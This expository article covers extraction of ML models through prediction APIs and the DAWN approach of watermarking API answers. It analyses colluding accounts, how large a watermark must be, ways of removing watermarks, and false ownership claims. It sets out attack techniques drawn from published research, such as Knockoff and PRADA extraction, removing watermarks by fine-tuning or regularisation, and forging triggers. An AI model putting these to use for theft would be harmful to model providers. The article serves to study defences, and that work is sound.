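# Distributed model extraction by colluding accounts and the size of watermark needed to verify it

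## Model extraction, watermarks and accounts

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's abilities by querying it and training another model on its answers. It concerns companies that keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send inputs to the model and receive its answers. The customer never sees the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, but anyone who collects enough answers can train a substitute on them.

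Providers find extraction hard to prevent, because a thief's queries can look much like any other customer's. Watermarking is meant to prove extraction after it has happened. The provider arranges for a copy to contain a few unusual errors, keeps a secret record of them, and later looks for them in any model it suspects. The more recorded errors the provider can point to, the stronger the proof. If an attacker spreads the queries over many customer accounts, only a few errors can be linked to each account, perhaps too few to prove anything about it.

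### Copying a classifier through its API

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated extraction on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, using their own models as targets. These were simple models, such as logistic regression, which returns a confidence value that is a known function of its parameters. An attacker can therefore collect answers and solve a system of equations for the parameters. On Amazon's service, 650 queries and 70 seconds were enough to produce an exact equivalent of a model that read handwritten digits.

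An attacker usually extracts a large neural network by training a copy rather than solving for the original's parameters. In *DAWN*, a paper on watermarking against extraction, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) ran one such attack, Knockoff, on a network that sorts photographs of objects into 256 classes. The attacker has none of the provider's training photographs, so uses others, in this case 100,000 from the public collection ImageNet. The attacker sends each photograph to the API and records the answer, a list of 256 probabilities, one for each class. The attacker then takes a freely available network that already recognises images in general and trains it further on the 100,000 photographs, treating the API's answers as correct. The resulting surrogate model classified 72.7% of test pictures correctly, against 74.6% for the original.

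Extracting a model takes little inside knowledge. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a Knockoff attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. Extraction can also be cheap. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues found that Google's minimum price for access to a customer's model was 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that rate, 100,000 answers would cost 50 dollars.

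An attacker may well lack suitable images. Szyller and colleagues also tried the PRADA attack, in which the attacker starts with a handful of real images, generates synthetic variations on them, and alternates between querying the API and retraining the surrogate. The attacker had ten real images per class and made about 25,500 queries to a traffic-sign classifier. The surrogate reached 61% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the original. The attacker's supply of data also matters for watermarks, because it determines whether removing the watermark from a copy is practical.

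The same idea applies to language models, where training one model on the texts another produces in response to prompts is called distillation. Distillation is a normal technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling another company's language model without permission is a form of model extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three such campaigns against its Claude models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The idea of a deliberately wrong answer is clearest for a classifier, however, because a text has no single correct label.

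### Why extraction strips out an ordinary watermark

In the older kind of watermarking, the provider trains the watermark into its own model. It picks some secret inputs, assigns them wrong answers, and mixes them into the training data. A large network has far more parameters than its task requires, so it can memorise these exceptions with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. If somebody later steals the model file, the copy still contains the exceptions, and the provider can show that it knows inputs on which the copy makes specific, improbable errors.

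Extraction is different because the thief never takes the file. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explain the consequence with a toy model. It takes two numbers, each between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The provider adds a watermark: whenever the second number is −1, the model answers 1 regardless of the first. An attacker who sends only ordinary inputs, between 0 and 1, never comes across this rule. The surrogate in their example learns the function

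σ(0.96·x₁ + 1.08·x₂ − 1) for inputs in that range,

where σ squeezes any number into the interval from 0 to 1 and a result above one half counts as the answer 1. This is nearly the right rule for the task. On the secret input, however, the surrogate's result never rises above σ(−0.04), just under one half, and so it answers 0. The watermark has gone, and the attacker did nothing to remove it.

Jia and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. In a small digit classifier, the secret inputs and ordinary digits activated largely different neurons, as if the network contained two models, and an attacker who queries with ordinary data copies only one of them. On the standard handwritten-digit dataset, the provider's model gave the planted answer on almost 100% of the secret inputs, and the extracted copy did so on 0.3%. The average for copies across their datasets was 5.8%. *A Systematic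 Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) likewise explains that distillation does not carry a watermark into the copy when the watermark is more or less unrelated to the main task.

Extraction often removes a watermark, but not inevitably. Jia and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes a network to represent secret and ordinary inputs alike, so that copying the task also copies part of the watermark. This raised the average share of the watermark retained in copies to about 38%, enough to identify a copy with 95% confidence in under 100 queries. That is a rather low standard of proof, since it allows up to one in twenty independent models to be wrongly identified as copies. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes keeping a watermark through extraction as "quite challenging". In its method, the provider simulates extraction during training,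 checks how much of the watermark the simulated copy has picked up, and adjusts its own model accordingly. The paper reports much higher detection rates than earlier methods.

Even when a watermark survives in this way, the provider cannot tell from it which customer's queries were used to make the copy, because every customer queries the same watermarked model.

### Marking the answers instead

Szyller and colleagues alter some of the API's answers and leave the provider's model unchanged. A component in front of the API uses a secret rule to pick a small share of incoming queries, returns a wrong class for each, and records the query and its wrong answer. Each of these queries is a trigger. The triggers and their wrong answers form the watermark, whose size, |T|, is the number of triggers.

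The attacker then embeds the watermark by training the surrogate on all the answers, being unable to tell the wrong ones from the right ones. A network large enough to learn the task is usually large enough to memorise a few isolated exceptions too. Unlike in the toy example, the attacker cannot miss the watermark by keeping to ordinary inputs, because the trigger pictures are the attacker's own and look like the rest. In the experiments, surrogates repeated between 71% and 100% of the recorded wrong answers. For the 256-class object classifier, the surrogate repeated about 94%, and the watermark lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

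*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of watermarks for image classifiers, calls a scheme of this type "active" because the marking happens while the model is in use, not during its training. The provider can choose triggers only from the queries that customers happen to send. Because it doesn't know which customers are thieves, honest ones get wrong answers at the same rate, so the provider has to keep that rate very low and the watermark is small. If honest customers could tolerate many errors, splitting the queries across accounts would be much less of a problem.

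The watermark can also be removed. Lukas and colleagues tested DAWN and ten other schemes against a broad set of removal attacks, and none of the eleven withstood all of them. Szyller and colleagues themselves showed that an attacker can use fresh pictures to extract a second surrogate from the first. For the object classifier, this cut the share of repeated wrong answers from 94% to about 10%, while accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The method requires plenty of data. With the traffic signs, where the attacker had few real images, the second surrogate was right less than a third of the time, so it was of little use. Collusion between accounts matters most when a second extraction isn't feasible, since an attacker with enough data can remove the watermark without accomplices. Splitting the queries, however, doesn't reduce accuracy. The API gives the same answer to the same picture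 whichever account sends it, so the pooled answers produce the same surrogate that a single account would have produced.

### The parties and what they can prove

Four parties take part. The provider owns the original model and runs the API. Accounts are the registered identities that query it; Szyller and colleagues call them API clients. The attacker trains a surrogate on answers that one or more accounts obtained. The judge tests a suspect model by sending the trigger pictures to its API, and declares it a copy if it returns the recorded wrong answer often enough. Both sides must trust the judge to keep the secrets and report honestly. The procedure works only if the attacker offers the surrogate to others, because the judge can't query a model that is used only in-house.

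A successful test can support two claims. Ownership verification means showing that someone trained the suspect model on the provider's answers, and it is directed at whoever runs that model. Linkability means showing which account's queries were used to train it, and it is directed at a customer. Szyller and colleagues list these as separate requirements but aim to meet both with one test by having the provider keep a separate watermark for each account. Different accounts send different pictures and so collect different triggers. If a suspect model repeats the wrong answers that one account received, it is a copy, and that account supplied the answers.

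Linking a surrogate to an account is harder than verifying ownership. The link implies that the surrogate is a copy, but a provider may be able to prove copying without being able to identify the account responsible. A mistake in ownership verification leads the provider to accuse the operator of an independent model, while a mistaken link leads it to accuse a customer who had nothing to do with the surrogate, even though the surrogate may well be a copy. A correct link still identifies only the account, which may be under a false name or belong to someone other than the person who trained the surrogate.

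That question becomes pressing when there are many accounts. Colluding accounts are those whose answers are used to train the same surrogate, regardless of who owns the accounts. Sybil accounts are created by one party to look like many users. They are also colluding accounts if the attacker pools their answers, but colluding accounts can instead belong to different parties, such as several firms that have agreed to share the work. The watermark is equally thin in both cases, but the practical limits on the number of accounts differ. Szyller and colleagues assume that real colluders will number "a few tens", presumably because willing partners are hard to find. The number of Sybils depends on how difficult the provider makes it to open an account.

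For an attack of 100,000 queries on the object classifier, Szyller and colleagues calculated a watermark of 27 triggers. If one account sends all the queries, the surrogate will repeat about 25 of the 27 wrong answers, based on the 94% rate they measured, and no unrelated model would plausibly do that by chance. If 27 accounts share the work equally, each sends about 3,700 queries. The surrogate still repeats about 25 wrong answers, but each account now holds about one trigger on average (some will have two or three, others none), and the case against an account with one trigger rests on a single picture. If chance agreements fall evenly over the 256 classes, about one in 256 innocent accounts with a single trigger will also show a match, and the match alone can't distinguish that account from the colluders.

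## How an API marks some of its answers

The number of triggers an account collects depends partly on chance, because Szyller and colleagues select them with a rule whose output looks random. For each query, the rule determines whether the API answers wrongly and, if so, which wrong class it returns. The rule uses a keyed hash function so that an attacker can't predict either outcome, but the API still gives the same answer whenever it receives the same picture.

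### Picking the query and the wrong answer

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, and even a slight change to the data gives a completely different number. DAWN uses HMAC-SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number and also takes a secret key, K_w, that the provider generates for each model. An attacker who has the picture can't work out its number without the key.

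The API splits the 256 bits into two halves. It reads the first half as a whole number and marks the query if

HMAC(K_w, x)[first 128 bits] < r_w × 2¹²⁸,

where x is the input and r_w is the watermark rate, the share of all queries that the API answers wrongly on purpose. The first half is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2¹²⁸ − 1, so it falls below the threshold for a share r_w of inputs. For the 256-class object classifier the rate was 0.027%, or about one query in 3,700. The highest rate among the six networks in the study was 0.426%. The 27 triggers expected from 100,000 queries to the object classifier are therefore only an average, and the actual number will usually lie between about 17 and 37.

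The second half of the hash determines the wrong answer. The API takes the model's real answer, a list of probabilities, and shuffles the highest of them among their classes. Suppose the model gives a picture 80% for horse, 15% for donkey and 5% for zebra. After the shuffle, the API might report 80% for donkey, 15% for zebra and 5% for horse. The shuffling method, Fisher–Yates, goes through the list and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one, using the 128 bits in this half of the hash to make the random choices. These bits are enough for up to 34 entries, since 34 entries have slightly fewer than 2¹²⁸ possible orders.

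Shuffling has some advantages over inventing an answer. It works for any classifier, and the probabilities look like those of a genuine answer because they are the same numbers. Even an attacker who knows that a particular answer is wrong can't undo the shuffle without the key. But the wrong class tends to be one to which the model already gave a fairly high probability. An independent model is more likely to misclassify a horse as a donkey than as a teapot, so accidental matches may be more common than if the API drew the wrong class from all 256. A shuffle can also leave the top class unchanged, so the judge checks that every recorded answer differs from the original model's.

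The provider publishes a hash of each account's watermark on a time-stamped public board and updates the hash as the account sends more queries. The judge can then confirm that the triggers in a dispute are the ones the provider registered.

### Identical and near-identical queries

DAWN chooses its triggers with a hash that depends on the picture and the key, not on the account or the time. Two accounts that send the same picture therefore receive the same answer, right or wrong, so an attacker can't find the wrong answers by comparing them. If the API chose its triggers again for every query, the attacker could send each picture from two accounts and keep only the answers that agreed.

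Near-identical pictures are harder to deal with, because changing one pixel gives a new hash and so a new marking decision. An attacker could send several slightly altered versions of each picture and discard any whose answer didn't match the others. Spreading the versions over several accounts would make the pattern hard to notice.

Szyller and colleagues therefore pass each input through a mapping function before hashing it. The function should give near-identical pictures the same value, so that the API marks all of them or none and shuffles their answers the same way. To build it, they take the activations of a middle layer of the provider's own network, say 100 numbers, and reduce each to one bit according to whether it is above or below its median for a sample of training pictures. An attacker can't compute these bits without access to the network.

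Szyller and colleagues tested the mapping on 10,000 handwritten digits, including 121 triggers, by querying ten altered versions of each. With small alterations, over 85% of the altered triggers kept both the same mapping and the same predicted class. With the largest alterations, the figure fell to 74%, although these also changed the model's predictions in about one case in eight. In all their other experiments, they left the mapping out and hashed the pictures directly, so their results on extraction don't show how well the mapping would work during an attack.

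*DynaMarks* (Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, 2022) says that DAWN does not protect against an attacker who sends many similar pictures of which only one receives a false label. The mapping function addresses this problem, but the only evidence for it comes from digits, so the objection still has some force. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a related attack that averages the answers to several altered versions of an input to cancel out any deliberate changes to those answers.

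The mapping would probably also make triggers arrive in groups. The PRADA attack sends many synthetic variations of a few real pictures, and the API would tend to mark either all the variations of a picture or none of them. Ten triggers made from one picture would be weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones, since a model that errs on one variation is likely to make the same error on the rest.

### Whether copies learn the wrong answers

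Szyller and colleagues ran PRADA against three small networks and Knockoff against three large ones. The networks classified images from four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Caltech256 (objects in 256 classes). Watermark accuracy is the share of triggers on which a surrogate repeats the recorded wrong answer. Szyller and colleagues counted a surrogate as verified if its watermark accuracy exceeded 50%.

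| Model copied | Attack | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of surrogate | Watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | PRADA | 98.7% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | PRADA | 91.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | PRADA | 84.5% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Traffic signs, large network | Knockoff | 98.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | Knockoff | 94.7% | 88.4% | 100% |
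| Objects | Knockoff | 74.6% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

All six surrogates passed, but the paper reports two different figures for what appears to be the same one. The main results give the large traffic-sign network a watermark accuracy of 100%, while the later tests of pruning and noisy queries start from 72.54%. Both figures are above the pass mark, but the lower one would be a much bigger problem for a provider who holds only a few triggers. In those later tests, the percentages for the digit network are all multiples of one thirteenth. This suggests that its watermark had 13 triggers, not the 109 that Szyller and colleagues calculated for this network, which would make its perfect score weaker evidence.

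The wrong answers hardly affected the accuracy of most surrogates, but they lowered the accuracy of the digit classifier's surrogate from 95% to 79%.

A larger watermark is harder to embed because the surrogate has to memorise more isolated errors. To test this, Szyller and colleagues trained networks with 250 triggers, which they regarded as an upper bound. They also gave the attacker ideal conditions, with the provider's whole training set and correct labels for everything except the triggers. With ordinary training, most of the networks still repeated over 90% of the wrong answers.

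The results were less favourable when the attacker used regularisation, a set of standard techniques that discourage a network from memorising individual examples. Dropout, for instance, switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and weight decay pulls the network's parameters towards zero. In several cases regularisation cut watermark accuracy to between 20% and 35%. The most worrying case was the small CIFAR-10 network. At the point in training where accuracy was highest, dropout had reduced its watermark accuracy from 92% to 25%, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures was only two percentage points lower, at 77%. With the digits, dropout removed the watermark but also kept accuracy below 54%. Regularisation didn't remove the watermark from the large traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 networks, which still repeated at least 73% of the wrong answers, presumably because they had so much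 spare capacity.

Szyller and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that regularisation won't defeat DAWN in practice. The first is that an attacker needs labelled test data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, because accuracy swung widely between stages of training, and attackers are usually short of such data. This seems a little optimistic, since an attacker could hold back some of the API's own answers for testing, and over 99% of those are the original model's real predictions. The second is that the provider can tolerate more disagreement. With 250 triggers, a surrogate that repeats only a quarter of the wrong answers still does so far more often than chance would allow. That argument depends on a large watermark, and the provider can't tolerate as much disagreement when an account has only one or two triggers.

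An attacker might instead try to find the triggers and delete them before training. Some detection tools look for a pattern shared by all the manipulated inputs, such as a coloured square in the corner, but DAWN's triggers are unaltered pictures with no such pattern. Szyller and colleagues tried another tool, which groups training pictures by the activations they cause in the trained network. On average it caught 67 of the 250 triggers but also removed 26% of the correctly labelled pictures, so it did no better than deleting pictures at random.

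An attacker who kept a list of all the pictures sent to the API could also recognise the triggers when the judge tests the surrogate, and answer them differently. The judge can prevent exact matches by adding noise to the triggers. With moderate noise, all the surrogates stayed above the 50% pass mark, though the object classifier scored only 52%. Szyller and colleagues argue that searching 100,000 pictures for the nearest match would take the attacker over seven seconds per query, too slow for a working service. However, they timed an exhaustive comparison, and approximate search methods are much faster.

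### Removing the watermark afterwards

Fine-tuning, or training the surrogate further on new data, can remove the watermark much as a second extraction does. Across the six networks, these two methods left watermark accuracy between 3% and 23%, too low for verification. How much accuracy the attacker's copy lost in the process depended on the attacker's data. The three attackers with plentiful natural pictures lost about 0.5 to 4 percentage points. With scarce data, the final copies were right between 30% and 64% of the time.

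The paper draws a firmer conclusion about pruning, which sets some of a network's parameters to zero. It concludes that pruning removes the watermark only by ruining the copy. But in the paper's own figures, the large traffic-sign surrogate still classified 97% of pictures correctly after pruning, while its watermark accuracy was 33%, well below the pass mark.

These experiments date from 2019 and used networks that are small by current standards.

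### Later designs

Chakraborty and colleagues have since criticised DAWN's wrong answers, because a false prediction can be unacceptable in malware detection or cancer diagnosis. DAWN also needs a server that sees every query, so it doesn't work for models that run on a customer's own device. In their alternative, the device uses secret parameters to move a small random amount of probability from the top class to another class, a method meant to preserve the model's accuracy. A surrogate trained on these answers acquires slightly skewed probabilities, which the provider can look for later. This check requires the suspect model to reveal its probabilities, whereas DAWN needs only the predicted class.

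Most later work has returned to training the watermark into the provider's own model, where it can still be lost during extraction. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested watermarks based on secret inputs unlike the model's normal data, in both ordinary neural networks and hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each class by a very long vector. After extraction, verification failed in every configuration on all four datasets, and the copies matched the secret answers no more often than chance.

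Designs that tie the watermark to the main task do better. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds each secret input from real pictures. It shrinks one picture from each of four classes, joins them into a single image and assigns that image to the class that an unmarked model considers least likely. The four classes are chosen to cover as much of the task as possible, so a thief who learns the task has difficulty avoiding the watermark. *DeepTracer* then extracts a practice copy and keeps only the secret inputs for which that copy gives the planted answer. In tests with three extraction attacks on three datasets, copies gave the planted answer on between 31.5% and 100% of the secret inputs. Unmarked models did so on none, and the threshold for verification was set at 20%. The lowest figures came from copies that hardly worked. The copy with 31.5% classified only 14% of ordinary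 pictures correctly.

*NWaaS* (2025), which leaves the provider's model untouched, verified the watermark in 10 of 12 extracted copies.

Comparisons between designs are less reliable than these numbers make them look. Two studies tested the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues on CIFAR-10. In *Class-feature Watermark* (2026), Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that copies gave the planted answer over 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues found rates from 1% to 80%, depending on the attack, and only 19% in the provider's own model, which had evidently not learned the watermark properly. Neither comparison includes DAWN.

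A thief can still attack a watermark that survives extraction into the copy. Xiao and colleagues developed a method for removing watermarks that are tied to the main task. Applied to four earlier designs, including the entangled watermark, it brought the rate of planted answers below 10% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points. *T2S* reports that simulating extraction during training also makes a watermark harder to remove from the copy later. DeepTracer's watermark kept at least 98.7% of planted answers intact when the precision of the copy's parameters was reduced to four bits each.

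Xiao and colleagues designed the class-feature watermark to withstand their own removal method. The provider collects pictures from several classes unrelated to the model's task and trains the model to treat them all as one class. An unmarked model would scatter these pictures over many classes, while a copy should keep them together. After both extraction and removal, between 65% and 89% of the secret inputs still fell into the expected groups. The paper's headline figure is at least 70.15%, but one of its CIFAR-20 results is 64.67%. The watermark lowered the accuracy of the provider's model by less than half a percentage point on four of five tasks and by 2.7 points on the fifth.

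This measure is more lenient than watermark accuracy because it also counts pictures that have moved together from the planted class to another one. In one marked model, watermark removal cut the share of pictures in the planted class to under 20%, but the pictures remained grouped. Unmarked models score between 7% and 15% on the lenient measure, compared with 0% for DeepTracer's filtered inputs, so a verifier using it has to rule out more accidental agreement.

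## How large a watermark must be to verify reliably

An unrelated model will occasionally repeat a recorded wrong answer by coincidence, so the judge must require more matches than coincidence could plausibly produce. The watermark therefore needs a minimum size, which depends mainly on how many classes the model has and how imperfect a copy the provider wants to catch.

### Passing the test by chance

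The judge counts the triggers for which the suspect model doesn't return the recorded wrong answer. If the number of these mismatches is at most e × |T|, rounded down, the judge declares the suspect a copy. Here e is the tolerated error rate, the share of triggers on which a copy may differ from the record.

Szyller and colleagues assume that an unrelated model with m classes is equally likely to return any of them, so it matches a given trigger with probability 1/m. Equation 3 in their paper gives the probability that such a model passes the whole test by chance:

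P = Σ C(|T|, i) × ((m − 1)/m)^i × (1/m)^(|T| − i), summed from i = 0 to i = ⌊e × |T|⌋.

Each i is a number of mismatches that the judge would accept, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The factor ((m − 1)/m)^i is the probability that i particular triggers all mismatch, and (1/m)^(|T| − i) is the probability that all the others match. C(|T|, i) is the number of ways to choose which i triggers mismatch.

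For the object classifier, m is 256 and |T| is 27. With e = 0.5, the judge accepts up to 13 mismatches, so a suspect needs at least 14 matches. The largest term in the sum is the one for exactly 13 mismatches:

- There are 20,058,300 ways to choose 13 triggers out of 27.
- The chance that those 13 all mismatch is (255/256)^13, or about 0.95.
- The chance that the other 14 all match is (1/256)^14, or about 1.9 × 10⁻³⁴.

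Their product is 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷. The term for 12 mismatches is about 300 times smaller, and the remaining terms are even smaller, so the total is also about 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷.

### Allowing for a million accounts

A provider who doesn't know which account supplied the answers has to test every account's watermark against the suspect model. With a million watermarks, the probability that at least one matches an unrelated model by coincidence is up to a million times higher than for a single test.

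Szyller and colleagues want the overall probability of a coincidental match to stay below 2⁻⁶⁴. With a million accounts, the probability for each test must then stay below 10⁻⁶ × 2⁻⁶⁴, which is about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶, or roughly 2⁻⁸⁴. The judge therefore needs 84 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the probability of a coincidence. With m classes, a matched trigger gives at most log₂(m) bits, which is 8 bits for 256 classes, 5.4 for 43 and 3.3 for 10. Even if a copy repeated every wrong answer and the judge accepted no mismatches, the watermark would need 11 triggers for 256 classes, 16 for 43 and 26 for 10.

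Accepting mismatches raises these numbers considerably. In the example above, 14 matches give 112 bits, but the judge has to subtract about 24 because there are 20 million ways to choose the mismatches, which leaves 88 bits, just above the target.

For e = 0.5, the paper gives minimum sizes of 27 triggers for 256 classes, 47 triggers for 43 classes and 109 triggers for 10 classes. The first two match Equation 3, but for 10 classes the smallest watermark that meets the target has 107 triggers. The difference may come from rounding. With 108 triggers, Equation 3 lets a model pass when exactly half of them match, which raises the probability to 9.4 × 10⁻²⁶, above the target. So 109 is the smallest size at which that watermark and all larger ones meet the target.

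These minimums apply to each registered watermark. If attackers split their queries among accounts, each account's share of the watermark (its sub-watermark) has to reach the minimum by itself, unless the judge tests several accounts as one group.

Correcting for many accounts adds fairly few triggers. For 256 classes, it raises the minimum from 21 triggers to 27, and a billion accounts would raise it only to 31. The target of 2⁻⁶⁴ affects the minimum more. A provider who accepted a one-in-a-million chance of any false match among a million accounts would need 13 triggers.

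The judge takes the number of watermarks from the public register. There may be more watermarks than accounts, because each update to an account's watermark adds a version that can serve as proof.

Testing a million watermarks of 27 triggers each would also take 27 million queries to the suspect's API, 270 times as many as the attacker used to train the copy. Szyller and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 watermarks would take seven hours on one graphics processor, or an hour and a quarter if the judge first tries five triggers from each and continues only with those that look promising. They assume that the queries are free. At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, a full test of a million watermarks would cost 13,500 dollars, and the suspect would probably notice it.

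### Choosing how many mismatches to tolerate

The provider can make do with a smaller watermark by tolerating fewer mismatches, but then it may fail to recognise real copies. By Equation 3, the smallest watermarks that meet the target for a million accounts are:

| Tolerated error rate | Matches required | 256 classes | 43 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| 0.3 | at least 70% | 16 | 26 | 53 |
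| 0.5 | at least 50% | 27 | 47 | 107 |
| 0.8 | at least 20% | 86 | 201 | over 1,200 |

The right error rate to tolerate depends on how faithfully copies learn the wrong answers. The object classifier's surrogate repeated 93.5% of them. If it has that chance of matching each trigger independently, it would match all 11 triggers less than half the time but at least 12 out of 16 more than 99% of the time, so tolerating an error rate of 0.3 would be enough. The surrogate of the small CIFAR-10 network repeated only 71%. It would have about an even chance of passing with a tolerated error rate of 0.3 and would almost certainly pass with 0.5.

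To counter regularisation, Szyller and colleagues suggest raising e to 0.8, which they consider reliable with 250 triggers. That's true for 43 or 256 classes, but with ten classes an unrelated model would match about 25 of the 250 triggers by luck, and 50 matches are enough to pass. By Equation 3, the chance of reaching 50 is 1.7 in a million. This weakens their reply to regularisation where it matters most, because the small CIFAR-10 network that lost much of its watermark to dropout has ten classes.

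A provider that aims for the minimum size will also often fall short of it, because the hash rule controls only the average number of triggers. If attackers who send 100,000 queries collect 27 triggers on average, nearly half of them will collect fewer than 27. Raising the average to 40 would reduce that share to about 1%, but it would also increase the proportion of queries the API answers wrongly from 0.027% to 0.04%.

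A watermark smaller than the required size can still be useful if the judge adjusts the pass mark to its size. With 256 classes and 12 triggers, 11 matches are enough to meet the target, and the object classifier's surrogate would reach 11 about four times in five.

### Registering watermarks and settling a dispute

Equation 3 is valid only if the provider can't choose the triggers after seeing how the suspect model answers them. Szyller and colleagues therefore require the provider to commit to its evidence in advance. The provider publishes a hash of its model on the time-stamped public board and links each account's registered watermark to it. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the triggers.

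When a dispute arises, the provider confidentially gives the judge its model, the account's watermark and the address of the suspect's API. The judge hashes the watermark, finds the matching entry on the board and checks that it refers to the model supplied. The provider must have published the model's hash before the watermark's. The judge then runs the trigger test on the suspect's API and confirms that the provider's own model answers the triggers differently from the record. The claim fails if any of these checks fails.

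The suspect's owner can contest the verdict by giving the judge the original model. The judge checks that this model answers the triggers exactly as the API does, then looks for its hash on the board. If the owner published this hash before the provider published its own, the judge treats the suspect as an original model. An owner who never published a hash cannot use this defence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with a time-stamped commitment when they wrote *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023).

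Szyller and colleagues point out that anyone with access to two models can look for inputs on which they disagree and present the second model's answers as a watermark. Registration is meant to prevent this, but the judge checks only that the watermark came after the provider's model, not that it came before the suspect's. A provider could therefore wait for a competitor to release a model and then register a watermark made to fit it. Liu and colleagues analyse a stricter version in which the watermark must predate any commitment to the suspect model and the judge checks that the wrong answers follow from the secret key.

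### Whether unrelated models match at random

The assumption that an unrelated model matches with probability 1/m is crude, since a good classifier doesn't choose classes at random. Liu and colleagues tested honestly made DAWN watermarks of 100 triggers on models trained independently. The highest match rate was 1% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, compared with the 10% used in Equation 3 for ten classes. The rates are probably lower because a good model usually gives the right answer, and the recorded answer is wrong. If 3% were the true rate, 17 perfect matches, rather than 26, would meet the target for a million accounts.

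The assumption may fail in the other direction when the attacker's pictures have little to do with the task. A Knockoff attacker sends the object classifier photographs that may show none of its 256 objects. If a photograph shows none of them, an innocent model has no correct class to output and might well output the recorded one, especially as DAWN's shuffle favours plausible classes.

Liu and colleagues' results don't establish how often this happens, because their triggers appear to come from the same kinds of pictures as the models' training data. But the calculation is very sensitive to this rate. If an unrelated model matched the object classifier's triggers 10% of the time instead of once in 256, its chance of passing the 27-trigger test would rise from 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With a million registered watermarks, the chance that at least one matched an innocent model would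 then be roughly one in eighteen.

Instead of relying on the formula, a judge can set the threshold by experiment. Liu and colleagues describe training some independent models, extracting some copies, and choosing a threshold from their match rates. Another innocent model might exceed a threshold set at the highest rate among the independent models, while a thief can escape one set at the lowest rate among the copies by weakening the watermark slightly. For DAWN on CIFAR-10, these two rates were 1% and 76%. Liu and colleagues consider the midpoint, here 38.5%, the most sensible threshold in practice.

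### False claims by a dishonest provider

Neither the formula nor this kind of measurement protects an innocent developer if the provider cheats. Liu and colleagues, who include two of DAWN's authors, studied a provider that registers adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a model gives a chosen wrong answer. These alterations often mislead other models trained for the same task, so the provider can register the pictures before the competitor's model exists, and a genuine time stamp doesn't expose the fraud. The provider does need training data similar to the competitor's.

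The attack worked in all four tests, with match rates above DAWN's usual 50% pass mark. When the accuser's and the victim's models differed in both design and training data, the victim's model matched 69.3% of the false DAWN triggers on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on the ImageNet subset. When they shared a design, the figures were 100% and 97%. By Equation 3, an unrelated ten-class model would match 69 or more of 100 triggers with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a judge who trusted the formula would be practically certain that a theft had occurred when none had. Generating the false triggers took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, excluding model training. On CIFAR-10, the match rate still exceeded 50% when the accuser's model was much less accurate than the victim's (75% against 86%).

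The result on CIFAR-10 with different designs and data fell short of the strictest threshold, 76%, although according to the paper's text, the attack beat that threshold for all but one of the schemes other than DAWN.

Liu and colleagues also made a false claim against Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, which matched 68% of the triggers. This exceeded all their measured pass marks but would be weak evidence under Equation 3, because the task had only two classes. A model guessing between two classes would match at least 68 of 100 triggers about once in 5,000 attempts, and a million accounts would require 84 triggers even with perfect matching. A dishonest accuser could overcome this by registering more pictures, and a thousand would be more than enough at the same match rate.

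### Remedies and their limits

The judge's check on the provider's own model is already an obstacle for the accuser, because pictures made to mislead that model would fail the check. Liu and colleagues argue that the accuser can get around this by training its model to answer the altered pictures correctly before registering them.

Another remedy specific to DAWN is for customers to sign their queries so that the provider can't alter the pictures afterwards. Signing each query would add a lot of overhead, but a customer could periodically sign a whole batch. A customer could still help the provider by sending pictures that are already altered. Liu and colleagues suggest punishing that customer instead of the suspect, but concede that this may not be realistic. The punishment would be pointless if the provider had opened the account itself under another name.

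A more promising check is for the judge to train several independent models and reject any watermark that makes all of them look like copies. These models would also test the assumption behind Equation 3 by showing how often honest triggers match by accident. The main risk is that an accuser learns about the judge's models by bringing repeated claims and then designs triggers that don't work on them. In *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, a talk on the same research, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues recommend making each claim expensive and note that the judge can spread the cost of training over many disputes. The check also depends on time stamps. Without them, the accuser can query the suspect model first and make triggers that work only on it, so that only the suspect looks like a copy.

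Some other remedies don't suit DAWN. The judge can't generate the triggers, because they have to come from customers' queries. A cryptographic proof that the provider followed the procedure wouldn't help either, because it can't show that the provider chose the pictures honestly.

Developers could also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In a test on CIFAR-10 with false triggers simpler than DAWN's, this reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5% but lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as normal, which is a considerable burden on innocent developers.

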